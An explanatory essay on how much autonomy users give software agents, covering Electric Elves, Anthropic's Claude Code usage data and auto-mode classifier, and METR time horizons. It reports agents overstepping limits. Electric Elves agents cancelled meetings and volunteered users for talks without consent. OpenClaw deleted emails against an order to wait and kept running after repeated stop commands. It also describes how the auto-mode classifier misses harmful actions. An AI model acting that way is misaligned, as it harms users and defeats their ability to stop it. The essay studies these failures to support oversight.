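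Horvitz cites the debate but sides with neither party. He agrees that agents often guess badly and act at the wrong moment, and he warns against using complex reasoning to patch a poorly designed interface. He also thinks that giving up automation altogether would waste a lot of its potential. His equations partly answer Shneiderman's complaint about interruptions, because they account for the disruption a question causes, and the program asks only when the answer is likely to justify it. LookOut addresses the complaint about surprises mostly by showing its guesses in an ordinary appointment form, which the user can correct, save or close, so the last step is direct manipulation.

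When the MIT agent's confidence is above the do-it threshold, it acts without the user's approval, so the disagreement about responsibility remains for those actions. Maes held that people should answer for their agents, as they do for any software that runs on their behalf. In the printed debate, Shneiderman added a story about lending an autofocus camera to a colleague, Alan Wexelblat. Nearly all the pictures were useless because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for giving no instructions, Wexelblat for using the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning. The user of a calendar agent is in Wexelblat's position. They chose the threshold and can foresee that some replies will be wrong, but they won't know which ones until they read the report or hear from a colleague.

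## Electric Elves, an office system that cancelled its users' meetings

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California gave each member an agent that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user as a speaker and order lunch. The group called the system Electric Elves and each agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes two versions. The first made mistakes such as cancelling a meeting with the division director. The second ran day and night for over six months without repeating those mistakes.

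Friday's actions affected everyone its user was due to meet. If a user was running late, their Friday notified the other attendees' Fridays, which notified their own users. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) reports that Friday located its user using their calendar, their computer activity, infrared signals indoors and a GPS receiver outdoors. It contacted the user through a window on their workstation, a Palm handheld computer or a mobile phone. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes how Milind Tambe, who led the group, got stuck in traffic while picking up a visitor from the airport. His Friday detected the delay from the GPS data and had his next meeting postponed without him doing anything.

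Friday's most common and hardest decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better but might not be reachable, and colleagues could be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for an answer.

### Two decision trees and a five-minute limit

The first design took its learning method from CAP, the Carnegie Mellon calendar assistant. *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes an early form of this design. When a user seemed likely to miss the start of a meeting, Friday opened a window that explained the problem and listed options, such as delaying the meeting briefly, cancelling it, or announcing that the user would not attend. A box at the bottom let the user say whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations.

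Friday used the answers to train two decision trees. One predicted which option the user would choose, based on eleven attributes such as the meeting's time and place, the number of attendees and the user's current location. The other used twelve attributes to predict whether the user would want to be asked. If the second tree predicted that the user would not want to be asked, Friday carried out the option predicted by the first.

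Friday therefore learned when it had permission to act, as well as what its user preferred. Users of the MIT calendar agent chose a threshold themselves, whereas a user of Friday gave permission in one case and the tree determined which other cases it covered. Someone who let Friday postpone a chat with a student might not have realized that the tree would treat a meeting with the director as similar.

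The researchers tried this design for two weeks with five people and reported results for two of them. One user's Friday stopped making mistakes after the first ten of twenty meetings, and that user gave it full autonomy. The other user chose a different remedy for almost every meeting, so Friday kept guessing wrong, and the user didn't let it decide anything. Both reactions were reasonable, but ten correct predictions are weak evidence of reliability. An agent that is wrong one time in ten will get ten in a row right about 35% of the time, and a short run of meetings is unlikely to include the rare one where a mistake matters.

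The decisions that users had kept for themselves caused a different problem. Friday asked the user and then waited indefinitely, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room and heard nothing. The researchers therefore had Friday carry out the first tree's choice if the user did not answer within five minutes.

This shortened the waiting, but it also defeated the purpose of the second tree, which was to identify the decisions a user did not want to hand over. If the user was driving or away from their desk and did not answer within the time limit, Friday took the silence as consent and made the decision itself.

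### The four failures

When the group began using this version around the clock, Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director. Scerri and colleagues blame over-generalization, meaning the tree had learned a rule that fitted its few examples but not this case. For instance, if a user has cancelled three minor meetings while travelling, a tree may learn to cancel any meeting whenever the user travels. Unlike Horvitz's formula, the tree also did not factor in how much harm a wrong choice would do.

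David Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit for his reply expired and it had to choose. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes would have done little harm and given Pynadath more time to reply. Friday could postpone meetings, but its rules for sharing decisions with the user did not include postponing a meeting to gain time.

Another Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was applying a learned rule correctly. Each delay made sense for the user over the next five minutes, but the other attendees had to keep changing their plans. Because the agent did not plan ahead, it chose dozens of short delays when one long delay would have been better.

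Finally, Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. Chalupsky and colleagues explain that Friday asked him first, but when the time ran out it followed a wrong rule it had learned from a few examples.

Five minutes was far too short a limit for that question. The researchers later estimated that users took an average of five minutes to answer at their workstations, an hour on a Palm, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. They also assumed that a user who had not yet answered was equally likely to do so at any moment. On these assumptions, about 63% of answers from a workstation would arrive within five minutes, compared with 8% from a Palm and fewer than one in 500 for questions about presentations.

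Scerri and colleagues accept that the decision trees might eventually have learned all the exceptions, but only from a very large amount of training data. An office is a bad place to collect that data because the system would wrongly cancel some meetings while it learned.

### Planning several transfers of control

The repair began by having the agent choose a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps, instead of deciding once whether to ask the user or act. Each step either passes control of the decision between the agent and the user or changes the arrangements with colleagues, usually by postponing the meeting, to gain time for a better decision. The agent follows the sequence until whoever has control makes the decision.

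Strategies can be written as sequences of letters, with $H$ for the human user deciding, $A$ for the agent deciding and $D$ for a delay. The original design used either $A$ or $H$, and the time limit changed $H$ to $H(5)A$, in which the agent decides if the user doesn't answer in time. Under a longer strategy, $HDHA$, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting, asks again, and makes the decision itself only if there is still no answer.

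To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected utility of each from four elements:

- $EQ(t)$ is the expected quality of a decision made at time $t$ by whoever then has control. It takes into account both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.
- $P(t)$ is the probability density of getting a decision at time $t$.
- $W(t)$ is the cost to the team of having no decision until time $t$.
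- A delay has a price, $D_{cost}$, and a value, $D_{value}$, which is the amount of time it gains.

Without a delay, the expected utility of a strategy $s$ is

$EU_s = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,[EQ(t) - W(t)]\,dt$

The formula takes the value of a decision at each moment, subtracts the loss from waiting that long, and weights the result by how likely the decision is to be made then. When control passes to another party, $P$ and $EQ$ change to those of the new decision-maker.

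If the agent postpones the meeting at time $\Delta$, a decision at a later time $t$ is worth

$EQ(t) - W(\Delta) - [W(t - D_{value}) - W(\Delta - D_{value})] - D_{cost}$

The team has already suffered the harm of waiting up to $\Delta$. After that, the harm builds up as if it were $D_{value}$ minutes earlier. Postponing a meeting by fifteen minutes just before it starts puts everyone back where they were fifteen minutes before the start, when an unanswered question did little harm.

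An invented example shows how such a strategy can give a better result. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 2. The user answers within five minutes in half of cases. Postponing the meeting subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, but if the agent then asks again, the user answers in a further 30% of all cases. If we ignore any loss from waiting, the strategies compare as follows.

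| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 |
| Ask, then act | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 | 6 |
| Ask, delay, ask again, then act | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) + 0.2 × (2 − 1) | 7.9 |

The agent needs the delay in only half of cases, so the delay subtracts 0.5 on average. In 30% of cases, it replaces a decision worth 2 with one worth 10, which adds 2.4 on average. The delay would therefore be worthwhile as long as each use subtracted less than 4.8. A second delay might not be worthwhile. If colleagues are now annoyed enough that it subtracts 3, and the agent needs it in the remaining 20% of cases but gets an answer in only another 5%, it subtracts 0.6 on average and adds 0.4, so an agent that made this comparison would not postpone a meeting fifty times.

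The example also shows that a time limit can work badly when the agent's decision is likely to be much worse than the user's. If the agent is likely to cancel an important meeting by mistake, so that its decision is worth −20 instead of 2, asking and then acting is worth −5, while the strategy with the delay is still worth 3.5. Scerri and colleagues calculate that the five-minute rule does well when the agent decides about as well as the user, and very badly when the user's decision is ten times as good.

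If waiting carried no penalty and the user always answered eventually, the agent would do best to wait, since it would then get the full 10. When there is a penalty, the researchers show that the agent should take the decision back once the expected penalty for waiting longer exceeds the difference in quality between the user's decision and its own. If the penalty grows at a steady rate and the user is always equally likely to answer in the next minute, the agent may never reach that point, because it has as much reason to wait after an hour as it had at the start.

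The model for meetings assumes that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. For a user who is in their office and has an active part in a small meeting, acting at once is worth 14.8, asking and then acting 41.9, and waiting indefinitely −277. For a user who is away from the department and has a passive part in a large meeting, acting at once and asking first are both worth 14.6, and adding a delay lowers the value to 7.7. These numbers come from rough estimates, so the ranking matters more than the amounts. No single rule scored well in every situation, so the agent had to choose its strategy according to the meeting and the user's location.

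### The Markov decision process

People move around while an agent waits for them, so the second version of Friday used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a series of actions when their results are uncertain. The model consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the present state, which is why the model is called Markov. Any relevant history, such as how many times someone has postponed the meeting, must therefore be part of the state.

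The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state so as to maximize the expected total reward. A program finds it by calculating the value $V$ of each state $s$ from the values of the states $s'$ that might follow:

$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The program starts with rough values and repeats the calculation until they barely change. The value of each state includes what may happen later, so the policy accounts for an action's later effects, which the decision trees could not do.

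Friday's model had 2,800 states for each meeting, mostly because it divided time very finely. The agent could ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting for various lengths of time, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend. It earned a reward if the meeting took place and a larger one if the user was there. It lost reward for rescheduling, for keeping people waiting and for contacting the user, and it lost more for a message to a phone than for a window on the screen. Each delay carried a larger penalty than the last, and an infinite penalty ruled out a fourth.

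Under one policy that Chalupsky and colleagues describe, if the user has not arrived five minutes before a meeting, Friday asks them what to do. If they are still missing at the start, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it postpones the meeting by fifteen minutes without approval. Friday still acts when the user doesn't reply, but it now delays the meeting instead of cancelling it, which is easier for everyone to accept.

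Each Friday acted for one person, but its reward function measured the benefit to the team. If colleagues' time had enough weight, the best policy might be to announce that the user would not attend, even if the user would have preferred everyone to wait. That may be fair, but the researchers made that choice for everyone when they set the weights. They were also users, so the weights applied to them too, but an employee whose company bought such a system would probably have no say in them.

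### Seven months of use

Ten people in the group used the second version heavily from June to December 2000. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were rescheduled, a count that includes regular meetings cancelled because of travel. The agents usually made at least half of these changes without the user. Chalupsky and colleagues report that the system monitored 1,128 meetings and that 285 were rescheduled, 230 by the agents and 55 by people. Neither paper explains why the totals differ.

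The agents did not repeat any of the four failures. Their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Group members sent each other very few emails about late arrivals and spent less time waiting in meeting rooms.

Friday also helped choose speakers for research meetings by auction. Each agent bid for its user, stating whether that person was able and willing to present. Scerri and colleagues list seven auctions. The agents settled five, and people decided the other two because of special circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. Because conditions hardly changed between auctions, the researchers found that they could replace the whole decision process with three lines of code that gave the team leader time to choose and then let the agent decide. On the records of three auctions, this simple rule closed the bidding within hours of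 the time the full model had set.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a single research group that built the system and tested it on its own members, whom USC Viterbi called "guinea pigs". The members understood why Friday made mistakes and could change the program when it did. They also worked together, so a colleague who received a wrong message could easily check it with the person concerned. A customer who bought an agent to deal with strangers would have none of these advantages. There was also no comparison group or count of how often meetings had moved before, so it is impossible to tell whether the agents reduced disruption or made postponing meetings so easy that people did it more often.

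The researchers write that most users felt comfortable with their agents, but they report no questionnaire or other measure of how much control users felt they had. Some users disliked having their location permanently on a web page, and there were worries about the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch. Some also began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. This was a small change of habit, but the agent was supposed to adapt to its user. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) lists privacy and the social norms of the office among the project's main lessons.

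### When the agent asks most often

Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, calculated a new policy for each value, and counted the states in which Friday would ask under that policy. As the penalty increased, the number of these states rose at first and then fell, although one would expect an agent to ask more often as mistakes become more serious.

Friday postpones a meeting without asking when a mistaken delay would do little harm. If rescheduling would be very disruptive, Friday can rule out postponing, and it more often announces that the user will not attend. It asks the user most often in cases between these two, where the choice is close and the user's knowledge is most likely to change the decision.

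The count followed the same pattern when the researchers raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, but for a different reason. When the penalty was high, Friday acted alone even though its own decisions were poor, because the user might not answer in time.

Friday also asked its user less often when it expected a slow reply, and if the expected wait was long enough, it made every decision itself. A user who is hard to reach therefore gets a more autonomous agent. This may be the best policy for the team, but the user has not chosen it and may be hard to reach because they are busy with something important.

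These counts describe the agents' policies rather than their observed behavior, and each state counts once, however rarely it occurs in the office. They still show that users cannot predict from the stakes alone how often an agent will consult them.

### Rules that users could set

Once the system was running, some users wanted Friday to leave certain decisions to them. They could not reasonably be expected to rewrite a reward function, so the researchers built a tool that let them set constraints forbidding or requiring particular states or actions. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. In certain situations, others let Friday do nothing but ask them, for example when they were in their office at the time of a meeting and knew they would answer.

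The program first marks every state or action that breaks a prohibition, then works backwards to rule out any action that could eventually lead to a breach. Among the remaining policies, it prefers those that satisfy more of the user's requirements, and it compares expected rewards last. A high expected reward therefore cannot lead Friday to break a prohibition. Scerri and colleagues prove that if the program finds a policy free of forbidden steps, the probability of a breach is zero.

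The proof assumes that the model describes the situation correctly. If Friday wrongly treats its user as having left the office, a rule that applies only in the office will not protect them. Even so, a constraint, unlike the tick-box or the MIT agent's threshold, sets part of the authorization scope directly, in terms the user can understand, and the program enforces it whatever the agent has learned.

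Users wrote few such rules. The researchers combined the rules of all users, which gave ten different ones, and tested them on a version of the model. Together the ten rules removed 1,180 of its 2,760 states and reduced the average number of permitted actions in the remaining states from about 3.3 to 2.5. No single user could or would supply all ten, so the designers' rewards still determined most of what Friday did.

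A rule against cancelling without approval would have prevented two of the original failures, if Tambe and Pynadath had thought of it beforehand. A rule that Friday must always ask would have brought back the problem of colleagues waiting for an answer that never came. Forbidding only the most harmful action works better, because the agent can still postpone the meeting while it tries to reach the user.

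The model did not cover undoing a decision. Scerri and colleagues mention as future work that the agent could take a reversible action and let the user undo it later. This would work better for a five-minute delay that nobody has noticed yet than for a cancellation, after which some people might already have made other plans.

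## How users of a coding agent hand over and take back control

Coding agents have far more users than Electric Elves, which had ten heavy users, so their makers can count how often people approve an action, interrupt the agent or leave it alone. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, combines the language model Claude with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. When the user asks for a change to a program, Claude Code reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes, it needs an answer or the user stops it.

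In early 2026, Claude Code asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could switch to auto-approve, which let it act without asking each time. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic examined how people used these options and when they took back control.

### Two sets of usage data

Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. The definition covers both systems that need approval for every step and systems that need none, so Anthropic had to measure autonomy separately.

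One set of data comes from Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish to see how long the agent works and when users intervene. Nearly all of this data concerns software. The other set is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running one command) from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The sample covers thousands of customers, though almost half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic cannot link these calls into sessions, and sampling individual calls gives more weight to jobs that take many steps.

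For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not read the data, so Claude labelled it. Most of the findings about the API depend on these labels, but turn lengths in Claude Code do not. Claude judged that 73% of the tool calls had a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic checked the labels and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%.

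Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is low partly because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. It also measures the share of steps rather than jobs. If an agent reads fifty messages and then sends one reply, only about 2% of its steps are irreversible, but the reply is the step its user most needs to see beforehand.

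### Longer turns and fewer approvals

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It has declined somewhat since mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled in the following weeks or because people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work.

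The rise was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concludes that better models do not fully explain the rise and that users were also learning to trust the agent with more ambitious work. That is plausible, but the rise concerns one turn in a thousand, and the typical user still waited less than a minute.

More experienced users used full auto-approve more often. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

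Part of the rise in auto-approve may reflect who kept using the product. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others to hand over control from the start.

### When the agent stops to ask

A coding agent can also return control to the user by stopping to ask for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify why the agent stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get a missing password or other access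 in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%.

Users of Horvitz's LookOut could see and change its threshold for asking them a question. Claude Code has no such threshold, because Anthropic trained the model to ask when a task is ambiguous. Readers cannot tell from the counts how many of its questions were unnecessary or how often it went ahead when it should have asked, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

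Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and about 16 in sessions where the agent made most of the planning decisions.

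This resembles the division Gransche recommends, in which people choose the purposes and machines choose the means. But the agent made about 30% of the planning decisions, and an agent that decides when a job is done may also be deciding how good the result is.

### What the interruptions show

Anthropic attributes the two rising curves to experienced users replacing approval with monitoring. New users check every action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action.

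Anthropic does not report whether the sessions with auto-approve are the ones with more interruptions. Its published figures for auto-approval and interruptions are both averages over users with the same amount of experience, so some people might be leaving the agent unattended while others, who still approve by hand, do most of the interrupting.

More interruptions could also mean more mistakes. If the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns and users catch half of these mistakes in time, they interrupt 5% of turns. That rate rises to 9% if users catch nine mistakes in ten, but also if they still catch half and the agent goes wrong in 18% of turns. The second case is realistic because, as Anthropic notes, experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on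 their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats that fall as good news and the rise among customers as a sign of active oversight. Both readings may be correct, but if they are, the number of interventions alone is not enough to judge how well people are supervising.

Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), which means they were paying attention to its work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). In most of these cases, users were steering the work. None of the five common reasons was that the agent was about to do something dangerous or unauthorized, though such stops may be among the corrections or the less common reasons.

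Requiring users to approve every action protects them less than it seems to. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who approve prompts all day stop reading them. The figure was 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would accept 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Researchers need to know which commands are dangerous to detect carelessness.

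Anthropic paid a research vendor to run a coding study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code of their own at risk, so they were probably less careful than they would be at work. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

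The same users are much more critical of the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of them. Users see a plan before the work begins, and it involves questions they care about, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the work, usually for a routine command.

The first half of Anthropic's explanation therefore holds up, since users lose little by giving up approval prompts they barely read. The second half still needs a comparable test, in which people watching an agent get a chance to stop a dangerous action. They have to be quick, because a command may finish before they react.

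Most users may not watch their agents closely. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited what their agents did, and most found supervision demanding even when their workload decreased. The autonomy they allowed varied far more between developers than between activities, which suggests that habit matters more than the risk of the task. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which is too many to follow line by line.

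But interruptions are a poor measure of how much people check the agent's work afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes earlier interviews in which developers reported four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. A programmer who leaves the agent alone for half an hour, then runs the tests and reads every changed line, has kept a good deal of control. As Anthropic points out, software work is unusually easy to supervise this way, so programmers' habits may be a poor guide to what will happen in law or medicine.

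### The automatic check that replaced most prompts

By the summer of 2026, users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off, which let them avoid the prompts. Anthropic had introduced auto mode earlier that year as a safer alternative. In auto mode, a second language model call acts as a classifier and approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

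The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since the user can review the edits later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve something harmful. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent started deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Auto mode is meant to block that deletion.

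When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. Users can also write rules against particular actions, much as Friday's users could.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A stricter version missed 6.6% of these unwanted actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, so Anthropic added a second step that reconsiders each block. Horvitz described this kind of trade-off, and Anthropic chose the balance for all users.

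In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Like the agent it checks, the classifier has difficulty working out from a few casual words what the user has authorized. Benchmarks now test how often coding agents get this wrong.

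Anthropic later applied auto mode to the 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with testers. The counts it published give the following results.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped only six more. A careful reviewer might stop many more, and Anthropic writes that auto mode is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

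Results from real use also favor auto mode but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen the mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts but wants more independent confirmation, particularly for attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Willison doubts, for example, that any classifier could recognize a malicious software package when the project's own instructions tell the agent to run it.

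On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Users can still interrupt the agent or return to manual approval. The share of sessions without manual approval is now a much worse measure of trust than it was in February, when such a session usually meant that someone had changed a setting. Users in these sessions may now simply have kept the default.

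### Running time, difficulty and supervision

Anthropic compared the longest turns in Claude Code with the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR had estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic took the gap as a sign that users give models less freedom than the models can handle.

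The two numbers have different units. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to the agent's results that can be written as

$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, or the task length at which that chance is one half, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

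The horizon therefore measures difficulty, and METR explicitly says it does not show how long agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked six times as fast would finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes, which is close to Claude Code's longest turns, so the apparent gap could disappear without any change in what users allow. Anthropic says that the measures are not directly comparable and, in a footnote, that it does not reason from one to the other, but it does so in the main text.

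A 50% chance of success is also a poor basis for leaving an agent unsupervised. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a 50% chance of success on five-hour tasks would have an 80% chance only on tasks of 75 minutes or less.

Freedom from supervision is a third quantity, and it can vary independently of the other two. An agent can work for 40 minutes on a hard problem while a programmer watches every step, or it can do a quick and easy task, such as sending meeting reminders, with nobody watching. In Anthropic's API data, Claude rated sending such reminders automatically at 7.6 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest scores Anthropic lists.

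METR's time horizon has grown quickly since the February study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) and found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

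The update also includes tasks that need judgement, such as designing new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the models' designs good enough to use. Users still have to judge work that has no checkable answer, even when a model has a long horizon on tasks that do.

OpenAI has published figures that come closer to measuring independence in real work. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's estimate, its agents completed without human intervention 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These figures estimate how often the agents could complete tasks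 without help, which may be quite different from how often the researchers left them alone.

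## An email agent that deleted messages and ignored the order to stop

Programmers can usually restore the files a coding agent damages, but mistakes with email are harder to undo, as Summer Yue learned in February 2026. Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes requests through chat apps and can manage its user's email and calendar.

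The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks and gained Yue's trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to check her real inbox too. In posts on X that Willison (2026) reproduces, she writes that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway.

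Yue's screenshots show the agent's commands appearing in the chat, including one with a comment describing a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands kept coming. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards admitted violating her instruction, apologized and promised not to do it again.

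Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* mentions only an attempt to delete them. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to restore many of them.

### How an instruction drops out of the agent's memory

Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it "triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. At each step, the harness sends the language model the text so far, including the user's request, the model's earlier output and the results of its commands, because the model does not remember the conversation between steps. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When the text approaches that limit, the harness has a model summarize the older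 part, and the agent continues from the summary, a process called compaction.

If Yue is right, her instruction to wait was one sentence near the start of a text that grew with every email the agent read. The summary then included the job of clearing out the inbox but not that instruction, so the agent could still delete emails and had no instruction in its input to wait. A small test inbox might never have filled the context window, in which case weeks of good behaviour there could not have revealed the problem.

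In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave it a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. A script kept prompting the agent to continue and never approved a deletion. The harness summarized the history once, when the history passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

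The agent deleted nothing before that point in any of the 20 sessions, but only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. The researchers resumed from each summary five times, with slightly different prompts to continue. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 continuations without the rule (37%), compared with two of the 25 with it (8%). When the researchers repeated the rule right after the summary, the number of continuations with deletions fell from 30 to 13. No session ran past 100,000 tokens without a summary, so the agent may have deleted some emails simply because it had worked longer. The effect of repeating the rule still makes Yue's explanation plausible.

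Summaries tend to lose such rules because they are meant to let the agent carry on with its task, so they focus on goals, progress and next steps. They are also very short. In wider tests by Wang and colleagues, 100,000 tokens shrank to roughly 550 on average, and the summaries kept only 17% of the standing instructions that the researchers had inserted. In one set of tests, a summarizer kept 80% of the instructions from the end of the history, 57% from the middle and 36% from the start, where users tend to state their rules. Labelling a rule as important helped, but most of the labelled rules still disappeared.

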